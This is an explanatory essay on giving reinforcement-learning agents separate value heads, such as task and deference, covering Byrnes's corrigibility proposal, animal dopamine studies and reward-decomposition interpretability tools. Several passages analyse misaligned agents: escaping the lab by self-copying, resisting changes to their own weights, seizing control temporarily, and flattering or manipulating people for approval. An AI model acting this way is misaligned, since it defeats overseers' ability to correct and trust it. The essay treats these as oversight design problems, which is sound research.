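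Reweighting could even make an old habit last longer. With the merged critic, the robot's first trip after the change ends in an error of $2 - 12 = -10$, which trains the policy away from the last step. Later trips produce similar negative errors at earlier steps. With separate heads and a social weight of zero, the task head predicts 2 and receives 2, so the summed error is zero. If the same weights apply to the policy's error, the policy learns nothing from the trip, and the robot would have to try sweeping and find it better. Byrnes expects the policy to adapt eventually, and it probably would, but the engineers might do well to keep using the old weight to train the policy for a while after removing it from the choice.

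Byrnes raises a bigger difficulty in *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 companion to his call for a new field. He points out that an agent judges a plan by its learned values, and the reward corrects those values only after the agent has carried the plan out. The values and the reward tend to agree in familiar situations and differ on new ideas. If the agent plans to copy itself out of the laboratory, a correction afterwards is too late. A new plan does have to pass through the critic, but the critic's predictions are least reliable for new plans. Separate heads would let an engineer see those predictions but wouldn't make them more accurate.

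### One number or several

Byrnes's proposal is part of a wider debate about whether an agent should receive one reward or many. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single number could account for intelligence in general. One of their examples is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. It might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, or even build a pebble-collecting corporation. They offered this example in support of their argument, but Vamplew and his co-authors thought the agent closely resembled the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Vamplew's group wants an agent to receive a vector of rewards, with components for safety, law and social norms alongside the main one.

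Silver and his colleagues reply that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues agree, but object that some good compromises are out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose the robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task return | Deference return |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 10 | 0 |
| Always wait for orders | 0 | 10 |
| Work, but stop when asked | 4 | 4 |

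With equal weights, the third policy scores 8 and the others score 10. Shifting weight toward one drive helps only the policy that serves that drive, so no positive weights make the third policy the best, even though most people would want it.

A designer could use a different rule, such as "do as much work as possible, provided deference reaches 4", and still send the agent one number. But nobody can compute that number until the day ends, because a penalty in the afternoon might push deference back below 4. The agent gets no feedback until then, so it learns slowly. It also has to track how much deference reward it has collected, since its best next move may depend on that. Vamplew and colleagues ask why anyone would give the agent this information and not let it learn from the vector directly.

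The agent has to use some rule $S$ to turn its vector $V$ into a choice. Whatever the rule is, a critic can call $S(V)$ the agent's single objective and say that the vector changes nothing. Byrnes has raised this objection himself with other researchers who work with several rewards, and he sees nothing wrong with describing $S(V)$ that way. He wants the vector because a person can look at $V$ before the rule applies and can change $S$ while the agent is running. Neither is possible with an agent that has only ever learned the final number.

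A sceptical reader asked Vamplew and colleagues for a benefit that wasn't an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into channels. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a single reward covering everything is hard to write, that the agent may be unable to learn the best compromise from it, and that the agent can't learn about any reward it isn't currently receiving. Only the third point is close to Byrnes's argument about control. It may well be an obvious consequence of having several channels, but it's no less useful for that.

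They go further than Byrnes on the policy. Their agent can learn the best policy for many rules in advance, then switch to one of these when people's preferences change. This would deal with the old habits and outdated predictions that reweighting leaves behind. They admit that the computation required rises with the number of objectives, and Byrnes had already rejected separate policies because they take too much computation. His version needs much less, but it gives engineers less control than the steering-wheel comparison suggests.

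### Requiring every drive to agree

The values stay separate until the agent chooses an action, so it doesn't have to add them. Byrnes suggested taking the minimum instead, so that the agent acts only if every component of the reward favours the action.

When someone called the robot away from the cupboard, its lowest value for carrying on was 0.0, from deference, and its lowest value for stopping was 0.5, from curiosity. Under the minimum rule, the robot therefore stops. If it gets better at tidying and the task value rises from 6 to 8, or to 800, the lowest value for carrying on is still 0.0. The minimum rule thus prevents the task value from outweighing deference, which under addition eventually made the robot ignore the call.

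But the deference value of 5.0 did not affect the score for stopping, which would still be 0.5 if deference wore down to 0.6. And when nobody is calling, putting away a drill earns no deference reward, so it scores no better than standing still, and the robot would do nothing for most of the day. A floor for deference that applies only when somebody has given an order would make more sense than a minimum over all the values.

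It also matters whether the agent takes the minimum before or after averaging. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to work all day or wait for orders all day. On average it gets 5 from each drive, so the minimum over its two value heads is 5, while a robot that works but stops when asked scores only 4. Yet on any given day the coin-tossing robot neglects one drive, so the minimum for that day is 0. Vamplew and colleagues call the first calculation the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return, and argue that an agent should be able to use either. A deference drive surely needs the second, because a person who needs the robot to stop today isn't helped by its obedience tomorrow. Value heads alone aren't enough to calculate it, since each has already averaged over the possible days.

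Byrnes came to think that adding up the values was probably a bad rule as well, because an excellent score on one safety measure could make up for terrible scores on all the others. He now leans toward strongly diminishing returns, perhaps with minimum acceptable levels. He doesn't mind if an early AGI is so cautious that it sometimes freezes, but he worries that programmers would keep turning the caution down until the AGI did something useful, and that too little caution might be left by then.

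### Thought assessors and later doubts

The proposal became part of a larger theory of the brain. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes's announcement of the end of a fifteen-part series, likens a brain-like AGI to a planning agent with a critic and a "multi-dimensional value function". The series calls the separate predictors thought assessors. Each one takes the agent's current thought as input and predicts one specific thing, such as a sweet taste or pain. The steering part of the brain combines these predictions into an overall evaluation of the thought. It can change how it combines them from moment to moment, which is why even the idea of cake becomes unpleasant when you feel sick.

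In an AGI, the programmers would choose the assessors. Byrnes suggests some for safety ("this plan doesn't involve deceiving anyone"), perhaps some for the task, and a third group that has no effect on decisions and is only for people to read. He half-seriously proposes 30,000 of these, one for each word in the dictionary. He calls the result "ersatz interpretability" because it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask in advance. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* adds to his criticism of relying on interpretability alone, citing the scale of the systems, the fact that they keep learning, and competitive pressure.

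An agent that judges plans by its current weights will tend to prefer a future in which nobody changes them, so it also has a reason to interfere with the engineers' ability to do so. A strong deference drive would count against such a plan, but the engineers might be trying to change the weights precisely because that drive had become too weak.

Byrnes has since turned from how to combine values to when an agent should stop updating them. If the values keep updating to match the reward, they will also reflect errors in the reward, a problem he calls over-sculpting. An agent rewarded for positive human feedback, for example, might learn to get it by threatening people's families. If engineers stop the updates early, the agent's desires depend on the accidents of its training up to that point and may not fit later situations. He calls this under-sculpting, and he doesn't claim to have a solution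 to either problem. Separate heads would at least let engineers freeze one drive while the others keep learning. A frozen deference value couldn't wear away through lack of practice, but the agent might no longer recognise an order in an unfamiliar form.

In *Reward Function Design* he also reprints an earlier sketch of a corrigible paperclip maker. The agent scores each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. The word "remain" matters because if the second concept covered only the final outcome, the agent could take control now and hand it back later. A deference head that predicts a sum of future rewards has the same weakness, because enough obedience later can outweigh disobedience now.

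By 2026 Byrnes had come to doubt that deference should be an AGI's main goal. He thought an AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. He preferred to build an AGI that cares about working out the truth and telling people what it finds, whether or not they like it. He thought a corrigible assistant would be harder to build and would work less well, although he expected his own plan to fail too.

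## Dopamine neurons and the separate valuing of food, drink and salt

Byrnes supported his design partly by claiming that the brain already makes separate predictions and combines them according to the body's current needs. Animal experiments can test this by suddenly changing what a rat's body needs. If the rat stores one merged value for each thing it has learned about, its preferences shouldn't change until it has tasted the relevant food again. If it stores a separate value for each need, its preferences could change at once.

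### The rats that ran to the salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with metal levers that came out of a cage wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. After another, it delivered sugar water, and after a third, nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. They soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

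After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They treated the sugar lever as before and mostly ignored the third lever. When salt water followed the salt lever again later that day, the rats liked the taste, but the lever became no more attractive. Five days later, with the rats' sodium back to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its appeal, though they hadn't tasted the strong salt water again.

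A merged critic can't do this. Suppose the salt water counts as a reward of −1, so the lever's value settles at −1. The drugs change the rat's body but not the stored value. If no liquid arrives, showing the lever repeatedly could only raise that value towards 0, yet the rats went to the lever the first time it was shown. For the value to become positive, the rat would have to taste the salt water and enjoy it.

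### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain the result with a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt. The total reward in a situation $x$ is

$$r(x) = \sum_i m_i\, r_i(x)$$

where $r_i$ is the amount of reward type $i$ and $m_i$ is how much the animal currently needs it. As in Byrnes's design, each type has its own prediction error, which corrects only its own value:

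$$\delta_i = r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x), \qquad \Delta V_i(x) = \alpha\, \delta_i$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error by which the estimate moves. To judge a situation, the animal multiplies each value by the current need and adds up the results:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

The need $m_i$ doesn't appear in the learning rule, so the salt head learns how much salt is coming, and the weight determines whether that is good or bad. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain could set each weight from the gap between the body's ideal level and its current one. Too much salt would make the weight negative and too little would make it positive, even in an animal that had never lacked salt before.

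In their simulation of the experiment, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|
| Salt head | 1 | 0 |
| Sugar head | 0 | 1 |
| Total in the normal state (weights −1 and 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Total when short of salt (weights 0.5 and 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merged critic in either state | −1 | 1 |

The 0.5 was chosen to match the rats' behaviour, so the model explains why the lever became attractive but doesn't predict how attractive. The rats' inborn value head for salt is also an assumption.

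A second example shows the same thing in a task with many steps. An agent wandered at random for 1,000 steps around a 6 × 6 grid with three objects. Each head received +5 for its own object and −0.1 for every other square. With all three weights at 1, the heads summed to the same value map that a merged critic learned. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, they immediately gave a value map for an agent that wanted the second object half as much as the first, and the third not at all.

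In another test on the grid, only one object was valuable at a time, and the researchers kept changing which. The agent with separate heads adapted faster than the merged one but still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute the need for retraining to imprecise estimates after limited exploration. The heads' dependence on the old policy probably contributed too, a problem the salt rats didn't have because nothing they did affected what they received.

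Some evidence suggests that animals learn less about a reward when they don't need it. Fish that encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable one that they had encountered while full. To allow for this, Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which need scales the error, which makes the update $\Delta V_i = \alpha\, m_i^2\, \delta_i$. A need at a tenth of its full strength then slows learning to a hundredth of the normal rate. If a deference head worked this way, setting its weight to zero would stop it from learning anything new about when people want to be obeyed.

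### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* sets out the standard account, in which dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error. For example, they fire more when a reward comes earlier than predicted and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. If the brain learns a separate value for each need, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another.

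Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that had recorded single dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for clearly different rewards. In that experiment, Lak and colleagues showed a monkey five pictures, three of which predicted different amounts of juice and two different amounts of banana. The monkey's choices between pictures revealed how much it valued each reward. It most valued the largest drink of juice, followed by the larger piece of banana.

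Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between responses to the best juice cue and the best banana cue was close to zero and slightly negative. If every neuron carried the same overall error, cells that responded strongly to one cue should also have responded strongly to the other. Two neurons fired clearly less than usual after the cue for banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. A neuron that tracked only liquid would do this, because banana brings less liquid than the average reward in the experiment.

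All 19 neurons fired more for more valuable rewards, but in seven the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. When the researchers shuffled the labels "juice" and "banana" 1,000 times, none of the shuffles produced as many as seven such neurons. The preferences were also fairly stable between the first and second halves of a session. One neuron seemed to track only overall value. It was recorded on the same day as a neuron that tracked juice, so day-to-day changes in the monkey's tastes can't explain the difference.

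The shuffling shows that the pattern in these 19 cells is unlikely to be chance, but it can't show that another monkey's cells would look the same. The monkey also wanted both food and drink throughout, and nobody changed its needs, so the recordings can't show whether the brain reweights separate values, which is the part of the model that explains the salt rats.

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever usually gave food and another sugar, and the researchers then let them eat their fill of one of the two. On the first trial afterwards, before the rats had received any more of that reward, its lever already caused a smaller release of dopamine than the other lever did. The model reproduces this because its weight on the unwanted reward has fallen. It had only two adjustable weights to fit eight measurements, though the match was qualitative.

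### Learning separate values from mixed signals

Millidge and colleagues propose two circuits that could do this learning. In the simpler one, each type of reward has its own dopamine neurons, which train their own group of neurons in the striatum, where the model assumes the values are stored. This is a critic with fully separate heads. The monkey's neurons don't fit it well, because most of them responded to both rewards in varying proportions. Fruit flies fit it much better, because they have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water and courtship, and these connect mostly to output neurons in their own compartment.

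In the other circuit, every dopamine neuron carries a mixture of errors. It may seem that the separate values would then be lost, but two different mixtures can preserve them. Let $f$ be the food error and $w$ the water error, and suppose two neurons carry

$$A = 0.7f + 0.2w, \qquad B = 0.3f + 0.8w$$

If food is 1 better than predicted ($f = 1$) and water is 0.5 worse ($w = -0.5$), then $A = 0.6$ and $B = -0.1$. No other pair of errors gives those two numbers. More importantly for learning, $A$ and $B$ are both zero only when $f$ and $w$ are both zero. A network that keeps adjusting until neither neuron signals an error therefore predicts both food and water correctly.

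If both neurons carried $0.5f + 0.5w$, they would also fall silent when the network overestimated food by 1 and underestimated water by 1. The total would be correct while each drive's value was wrong, and the mistake would show only when the animal's needs changed. So the signals can be mixed, but there must be at least as many independent mixtures as drives.

The simulated circuit had 10 dopamine neurons and 50 striatal neurons. It learned the monkey's five cues over 100,000 trials, while the needs for juice and banana varied at random. When the researchers set the need for juice to 1 and for banana to 0 after training, the circuit's total output was close to the correct value for each juice cue and close to zero for each banana cue. The output was similarly accurate when the two needs were reversed.

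This required several assumptions. The signals from each type of reward had to have the same total strength across the dopamine neurons, or the circuit would have counted one reward more heavily than another. The striatum also had to receive information about the current needs. Millidge and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons could signal these needs through slow changes in their activity and errors through short bursts. Varying the needs during training was probably important too, because training with both needs always at full strength would have done little to teach the circuit what each contributed.

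In the simulation, the connections from dopamine neurons back to the striatum were random and never changed. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, would require them to match the connections from the striatum to the dopamine neurons. The connections from the striatum gradually came to resemble the fixed ones, and a partial match was enough for learning. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows that broad, unspecific dopamine connections can in principle carry a usable error with several components, but leaves open whether the striatum uses it.

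Mixing the errors can therefore leave the values separate, but it makes them harder to read. No single neuron in the simulated circuit holds the value of juice, so an observer would have to set the needs to one drive at a time and watch the total output. An engineer could do this with an artificial agent if the weights were accessible. But the simulated task lasted only one step and had two frequent rewards. A deference reward would probably be much rarer, so the circuit might learn to predict everything else well long before it learned to predict deference.

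### Newer recordings in mice

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, recorded single dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that one tone signaled food and another signaled water. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 neurons responded to both tones, as did 62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other, which counts against separate groups of neurons for food and water. But the correlation was moderate, with one response accounting for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the other. The remaining variation could reflect differences in how neurons weight food and water, as well as noise.

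Hunger and thirst changed the responses selectively. In hungry mice, the average response to the food tone was nearly three times as large as the response to the water tone, while in thirsty mice the response to the water tone was larger. When the researchers artificially activated hunger neurons in mice that had eaten, the response to the food tone more than doubled and the response to the water tone didn't significantly change. Mamaligas and colleagues think the adjustment probably happens before the signals reach the dopamine neurons' cell bodies, because making a neuron that responds to both tones generally more excitable would strengthen both responses. The drives could therefore have separate inputs that merge inside these neurons.

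Another experiment suggests that the need multiplies something the animal has learned. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, activating hunger neurons raised the dopamine response to unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets only modestly at first, but much more once the mice had experience with them. There was no such increase for a plastic tube. This is roughly what one would expect if a large weight has little effect until the head has learned what to predict.

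Dopamine responses to food and water are more clearly separate after the animal has swallowed them. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found that 39% of dopamine neurons became active about ten minutes after thirsty mice started drinking, as the water reached the blood. When the researchers put water or liquid food directly into the stomach, a neuron's response to one didn't predict its response to the other. The mice learned to prefer whichever drink rehydrated them better, and silencing dopamine neurons after the mice drank prevented this learning.

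Within the same brain region, tones and tastes seem to activate mostly shared neurons, while the slower signals about what the body has absorbed activate different ones. Neither study tested whether an error about food changes only a stored value for food.

### Other explanations of the salt experiment

A rat that plans could remember that the lever brings salt and work out that salt is now worth having. Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats must have remembered the taste, but they point out that a planner normally also needs to have learned that the outcome is good, and these rats had only found the salt disgusting. They also cite experiments in which rats short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again.

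In *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes discusses a similar failure with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead, they didn't favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes proposes that one large thought assessor predicts how good things will be overall, while hundreds of small ones predict particular bodily events. The small ones let preferences change instantly but look only a few seconds ahead. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt water came as soon as it went back in, whereas rats that pressed a lever for a drink still had to walk over and get it.

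If this is right, the rat's brain is a weaker precedent for separate value heads than the salt result suggests. Its separate predictions would cover what is about to happen, while longer plans would depend mainly on a merged value. A robot built this way would have a deference head that works when somebody shouts "stop" but has little effect on whether the robot chooses a plan that leads it to disobey an hour later.

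Byrnes also suggests that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their ordinary feed was probably a little salty. A merged critic that received the body's state as an input could then have learned that salty things are good when the body is low on salt, and applied this to the lever. This explanation would need no separate heads, though Byrnes prefers a different one. Millidge and colleagues object that such a critic would take much longer to train and might fail in a bodily state it wasn't trained on.

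The successor representation, a relative of the successor features that a commenter had mentioned to Byrnes, also allows revaluation without planning. It stores how often each situation tends to follow every other. On the 6 × 6 grid it did about as well as the Reward Bases model but stored 1,296 numbers instead of 108. However, it can handle any new reward, including one nobody anticipated. With separate heads, an engineer can only reweight the drives included at the start, so one who left out deference couldn't add it later by changing a weight.

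Robinson and Berridge favour a theory in which the body's current state transforms a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) gives this theory a mathematical form. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, a factor $\kappa$ adds $\log \kappa$ to the learned reward, which changes nothing when $\kappa = 1$ and can turn a negative value positive when $\kappa$ is large. But if salt shortage raised $\kappa$ for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should have become attractive too. It didn't, so the brain must have stored that one lever meant salt. This is a weaker claim than that the brain has a full value head for salt, and the experiment supports it more directly.

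### A common currency

Many neuroscientists have argued that the brain converts food, drink and everything else into a common currency of value, because an animal that can pursue only one at a time has to compare them. Lak and colleagues interpreted their own recordings this way, and all 19 neurons fired more for more valuable rewards, which supports that reading. The Reward Bases model also produces a single final value, $V(x)$, so the disagreement is over whether the brain merges the drives before it learns from them or only when it chooses.

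Dopamine neurons could respond differently to different events even if the brain merged the drives first. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a model in which each neuron calculates its error from only some features of the situation, such as what the animal sees. As Millidge and colleagues explain, the errors in that model still add up to one ordinary error and train one value. An observer could find a "juice neuron" and wrongly conclude that the brain had a separate value for juice.

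Needs may also combine in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines reward as a reduction in the body's overall distance from its ideal state. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and has enough water. One unit of food reduces the distance from 3 to 2, a reward of 1. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the distance falls from $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ to $\sqrt{4+16} \approx 4.47$, and the same food earns a reward of only 0.53. Separate heads could allow for this if thirst lowered the weight on food. In an agent built this way, another strong need would reduce the influence of deference even though the deference head's predictions stayed the same.

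An experiment could test whether dopamine neurons train separate values or contribute to one overall value. Researchers would stimulate the neurons that prefer juice while an animal sees a new cue, then measure how much the cue attracts the animal when it is thirsty on one day and hungry on another. The cue should be much more attractive on the thirsty day if those neurons train a separate value for juice, and about equally attractive on both days if they contribute to one overall value.

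## Reading an agent's motives from its value heads

Engineers can print the output of every value head in an artificial agent at every step, whereas neuroscientists have to infer an animal's separate values from its behaviour and from recordings of a few cells. Using those outputs to explain why the agent acted as it did is harder. Researchers have tried this with engineers debugging their own agents and with people who had no training in machine learning.

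### One head for each reward

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI wanted to diagnose learning failures in agents without repeatedly retraining them. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they give the critic one value head per reward component and train the policy on the weighted sum of the heads' outputs. Each head keeps the algorithm's usual update. The method works for most actor-critic agents, which have a policy network as well as a critic.

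They applied it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robots that choose continuous quantities such as motor forces, and called the result SAC-D. SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting somewhat randomly so that it keeps exploring. In SAC-D, this bonus has its own head.

SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy that seeks high values will otherwise exploit a critic's overestimates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each head turned out to be a mistake. Suppose one critic predicts 5 for task and 2 for deference, and the other predicts 3 and 5. The lower task value and the lower deference value add up to 5, which is below both critics' totals of 7 and 8. SAC-D instead uses all the heads from the critic with the lower total, which gives 7.

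With this correction and a method for handling gradient conflicts, SAC-D matched or slightly beat SAC overall on eight simulated tasks. An engineer can therefore use separate heads without making the agent perform worse, though on one task the full method trained at 26 steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC.

### A large value that decides nothing

Suppose somebody gives the workshop robot an order, and its heads read:

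| | Comply | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Deference head | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Task head | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 9.2 | 9.5 |

The robot ignores the order because complying would gain it only 0.1 in deference value and lose it 0.4 in task value. Deference makes up 94% of the value of ignoring the order, but the robot would get nearly all of that deference value whichever action it chose, perhaps because it will receive many more orders today and obey most of them. An engineer who looked only at the size of the predictions would therefore wrongly think the robot cared about little besides deference. The robot would still ignore the order if the deference head were removed, since the task value is 0.6 for ignoring and 0.2 for complying. If the task head were removed instead, it would comply, since the deference value is 9.0 for complying and 8.9 for ignoring.

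MacGlashan and colleagues designed their influence metric to tell these cases apart. Ideally, an engineer would train a second agent without drive $i$ and measure how far its action differs from the first agent's:

$$\mathcal{I}_i^*(s) = \lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \rVert$$

That means a new agent for every drive, so they approximate it twice. First, they keep the trained heads and compare the best action under the full total with the best action under the total without head $i$. Second, because it is slow to search for the best of infinitely many motor commands, they compare only the directions in which the two totals would push the current action $a$:

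$$I_i(s) = \lambda \lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \rVert = \lambda\, |w_i|\, \lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$$

Here $\lambda$ is a step size. The second equality holds because the two totals differ only by $w_i Q_i$. The metric therefore measures how steeply one head's value changes with the action. A value that is large but nearly flat, like the robot's 9.0 and 8.9, scores close to zero. To compare drives, they divide each score by the sum of all scores and call the result fractional influence.

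The second approximation can mislead when two drives conflict. Suppose somebody asks the robot to slow down, and it can choose any speed $v$ from 0 to 10. Let the deference value be $-v^2$ and the task value $-k(10-v)^2$, where a larger $k$ means a stronger task drive. Without the deference drive, the robot would always choose a speed of 10.

| Task strength $k$ | Chosen speed | Reduction due to deference | Steepness of deference value |
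|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

As the task drive grows, deference slows the robot only a fifth as much, yet the slope of the deference value nearly doubles. The fractional influence is 50% in both rows because the task and deference slopes cancel at the best speed. Neither measure shows that deference is having less effect, so an engineer who wants to check for this should recompute the best action without the deference drive wherever that is practical.

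### A walker that was afraid to fall

In one test of SAC-D, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross a course with pits and other obstacles. A robot that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to walk forward. Early in training, the head for the falling penalty had much more influence than the head for forward progress, whose predictions stayed near zero. In many episodes the robot hardly moved.

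In response, MacGlashan and colleagues cut the weight on the penalty for falling to 0.01, then raised it to nearly 1 over a million training steps. The robots made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 steps. A robot with a penalty for disobedience might also freeze, since a robot that does nothing rarely disobeys an order. Its designers could use the same remedy, but the robot would form its first habits while deference had little weight.

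They also plotted each head's influence step by step for a trained walker. Forward progress had the most influence except at two moments, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it was stuck and the falling head kept it upright. Averaged over the run, the falling penalty would have looked unimportant. A deference drive could look the same, so its influence needs checking at the moments when somebody gives an order.

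The researchers found other problems by comparing the heads' predictions with the rewards that followed. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent landed well, but its landing head gave a flat prediction near the end of each episode while the true return kept changing. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. The researchers added an input that measured how long the lander had been still, then trained new value functions with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the input cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.52 to 0.996. A deference head would have the same problem if people gave their orders through a channel that the critic couldn't observe.

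The lander's crash penalty could only be zero or negative, but once the agent had learned to land, the crash head's predictions sometimes rose above zero, as if crashing could earn points. The problem was worst when the researchers cut the agent's memory of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, probably because few crashes were left in it. They fixed the predictions by capping the training targets at zero and penalising positive outputs. This made the crash head easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent landed.

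Juozapaitis and colleagues saw penalty heads output positive values in a lander trained with local Q-learning. They traced the fault to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early on, and later updates used those values as targets and amplified them.

A deference head might drift in the same way in a robot that people seldom correct. An engineer would notice a penalty with an impossible sign, but a deference value that drifted from 5.0 to 3.5 would still be a possible value, and only new orders would show which number was right.

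MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates represent what the agent expects, which may not be true, and that people who rely on them for real decisions may draw wrong conclusions. They add that the heads are a weaker guide to behaviour when the policy learns from received returns rather than from the critic.

### Reward bars and the shortest sufficient reason

Influence plots suit an engineer watching a whole training run. Someone who wants to know why the robot took a particular action can look at reward bars, a chart with one bar for each head's value. Such explanations are still fairly rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works that explain actions by their expected outcomes, and only 10 of those use rewards.

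Juozapaitis and colleagues also plot the difference between two actions, drive by drive:

$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

For the ignored order, the tall bars disappear. Ignoring the order has a bar of +0.4 for task and −0.1 for deference, so the task drive clearly outweighed the deference drive.

With a dozen drives, the chart becomes hard to read, so they define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the robot complies with a different order, and the differences between complying and ignoring are:

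| Drive | Comply minus ignore |
|---|---|
| Deference | +3.0 |
| Social | +1.5 |
| Curiosity | +0.2 |
| Task | −3.2 |
| Saving battery | −0.3 |

The disadvantages of complying total 3.5. The first step is to find the smallest set of advantages that exceeds this total. Deference alone is not enough, but deference and social reward together make 4.5. The second step is to find the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both advantages necessary. Without the smaller advantage, the other would be 3.0, and the task disadvantage of 3.2 exceeds that on its own. The explanation is therefore that the robot complied for deference and social reward, despite the disadvantage to the task.

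This is more informative than knowing only that the robot obeyed. If the robot could not have pleased the person giving the order, the social difference would have been zero and the robot would have carried on working.

Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to a lander that had learned well. Close to the landing pad, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted of rewards for low speed and for being near the pad. This surprised them, because they thought avoiding a crash should matter most there. These were shaping rewards, hints that designers add to speed up learning. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected the agent's decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues found that shaping rewards kept a large influence in their lander too. A designer who taught deference with small bonuses, such as one for turning towards whoever is speaking, might end up with a robot that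 turns towards the speaker but doesn't stop what it is doing.

### People who had never studied AI

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed reward bars to people outside the field. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on a map. The agent had six kinds of reward, including one for damage to an enemy fort and another for damage to a friendly one.

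One group of participants saw only the game. The other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

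Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither ($p = 0.005$). The bars did make a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not ($p = 0.012$). Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars.

The agent also had a fault that participants could find. Its heads predicted heavy losses from harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies, although after training it never attacked a friend if it had another option. It had learned with Sarsa, so its predictions took into account the random attacks it made while exploring. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly one in eight of the people who could have spotted it from the bars. At that rate, a single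 supervisor would probably miss such a fault, though a team of inspectors might catch it.

The bars were less useful for predicting what the agent would do next. None of the groups improved with practice. At the tenth decision, everybody who had only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained of too much information. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

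In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could tell which of two rewards an agent put first, which is closer to the question about deference. After screening, 127 people judged agents on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents that played Pac-Man. Half the conditions showed short videos of the agent, and the other half showed still images with reward bars. Within each half, the moments shown were either sampled at random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks moments when the choice of action makes a big difference to the total value.

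People with bars did significantly better in both settings. But they had trouble when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. These are the shares of correct answers:

| What people saw | Driver | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, HIGHLIGHTS moments | 55% | 31% |
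| Bars, random moments | 44% | 20% |
| Video, HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Video, random moments | 18% | 12% |

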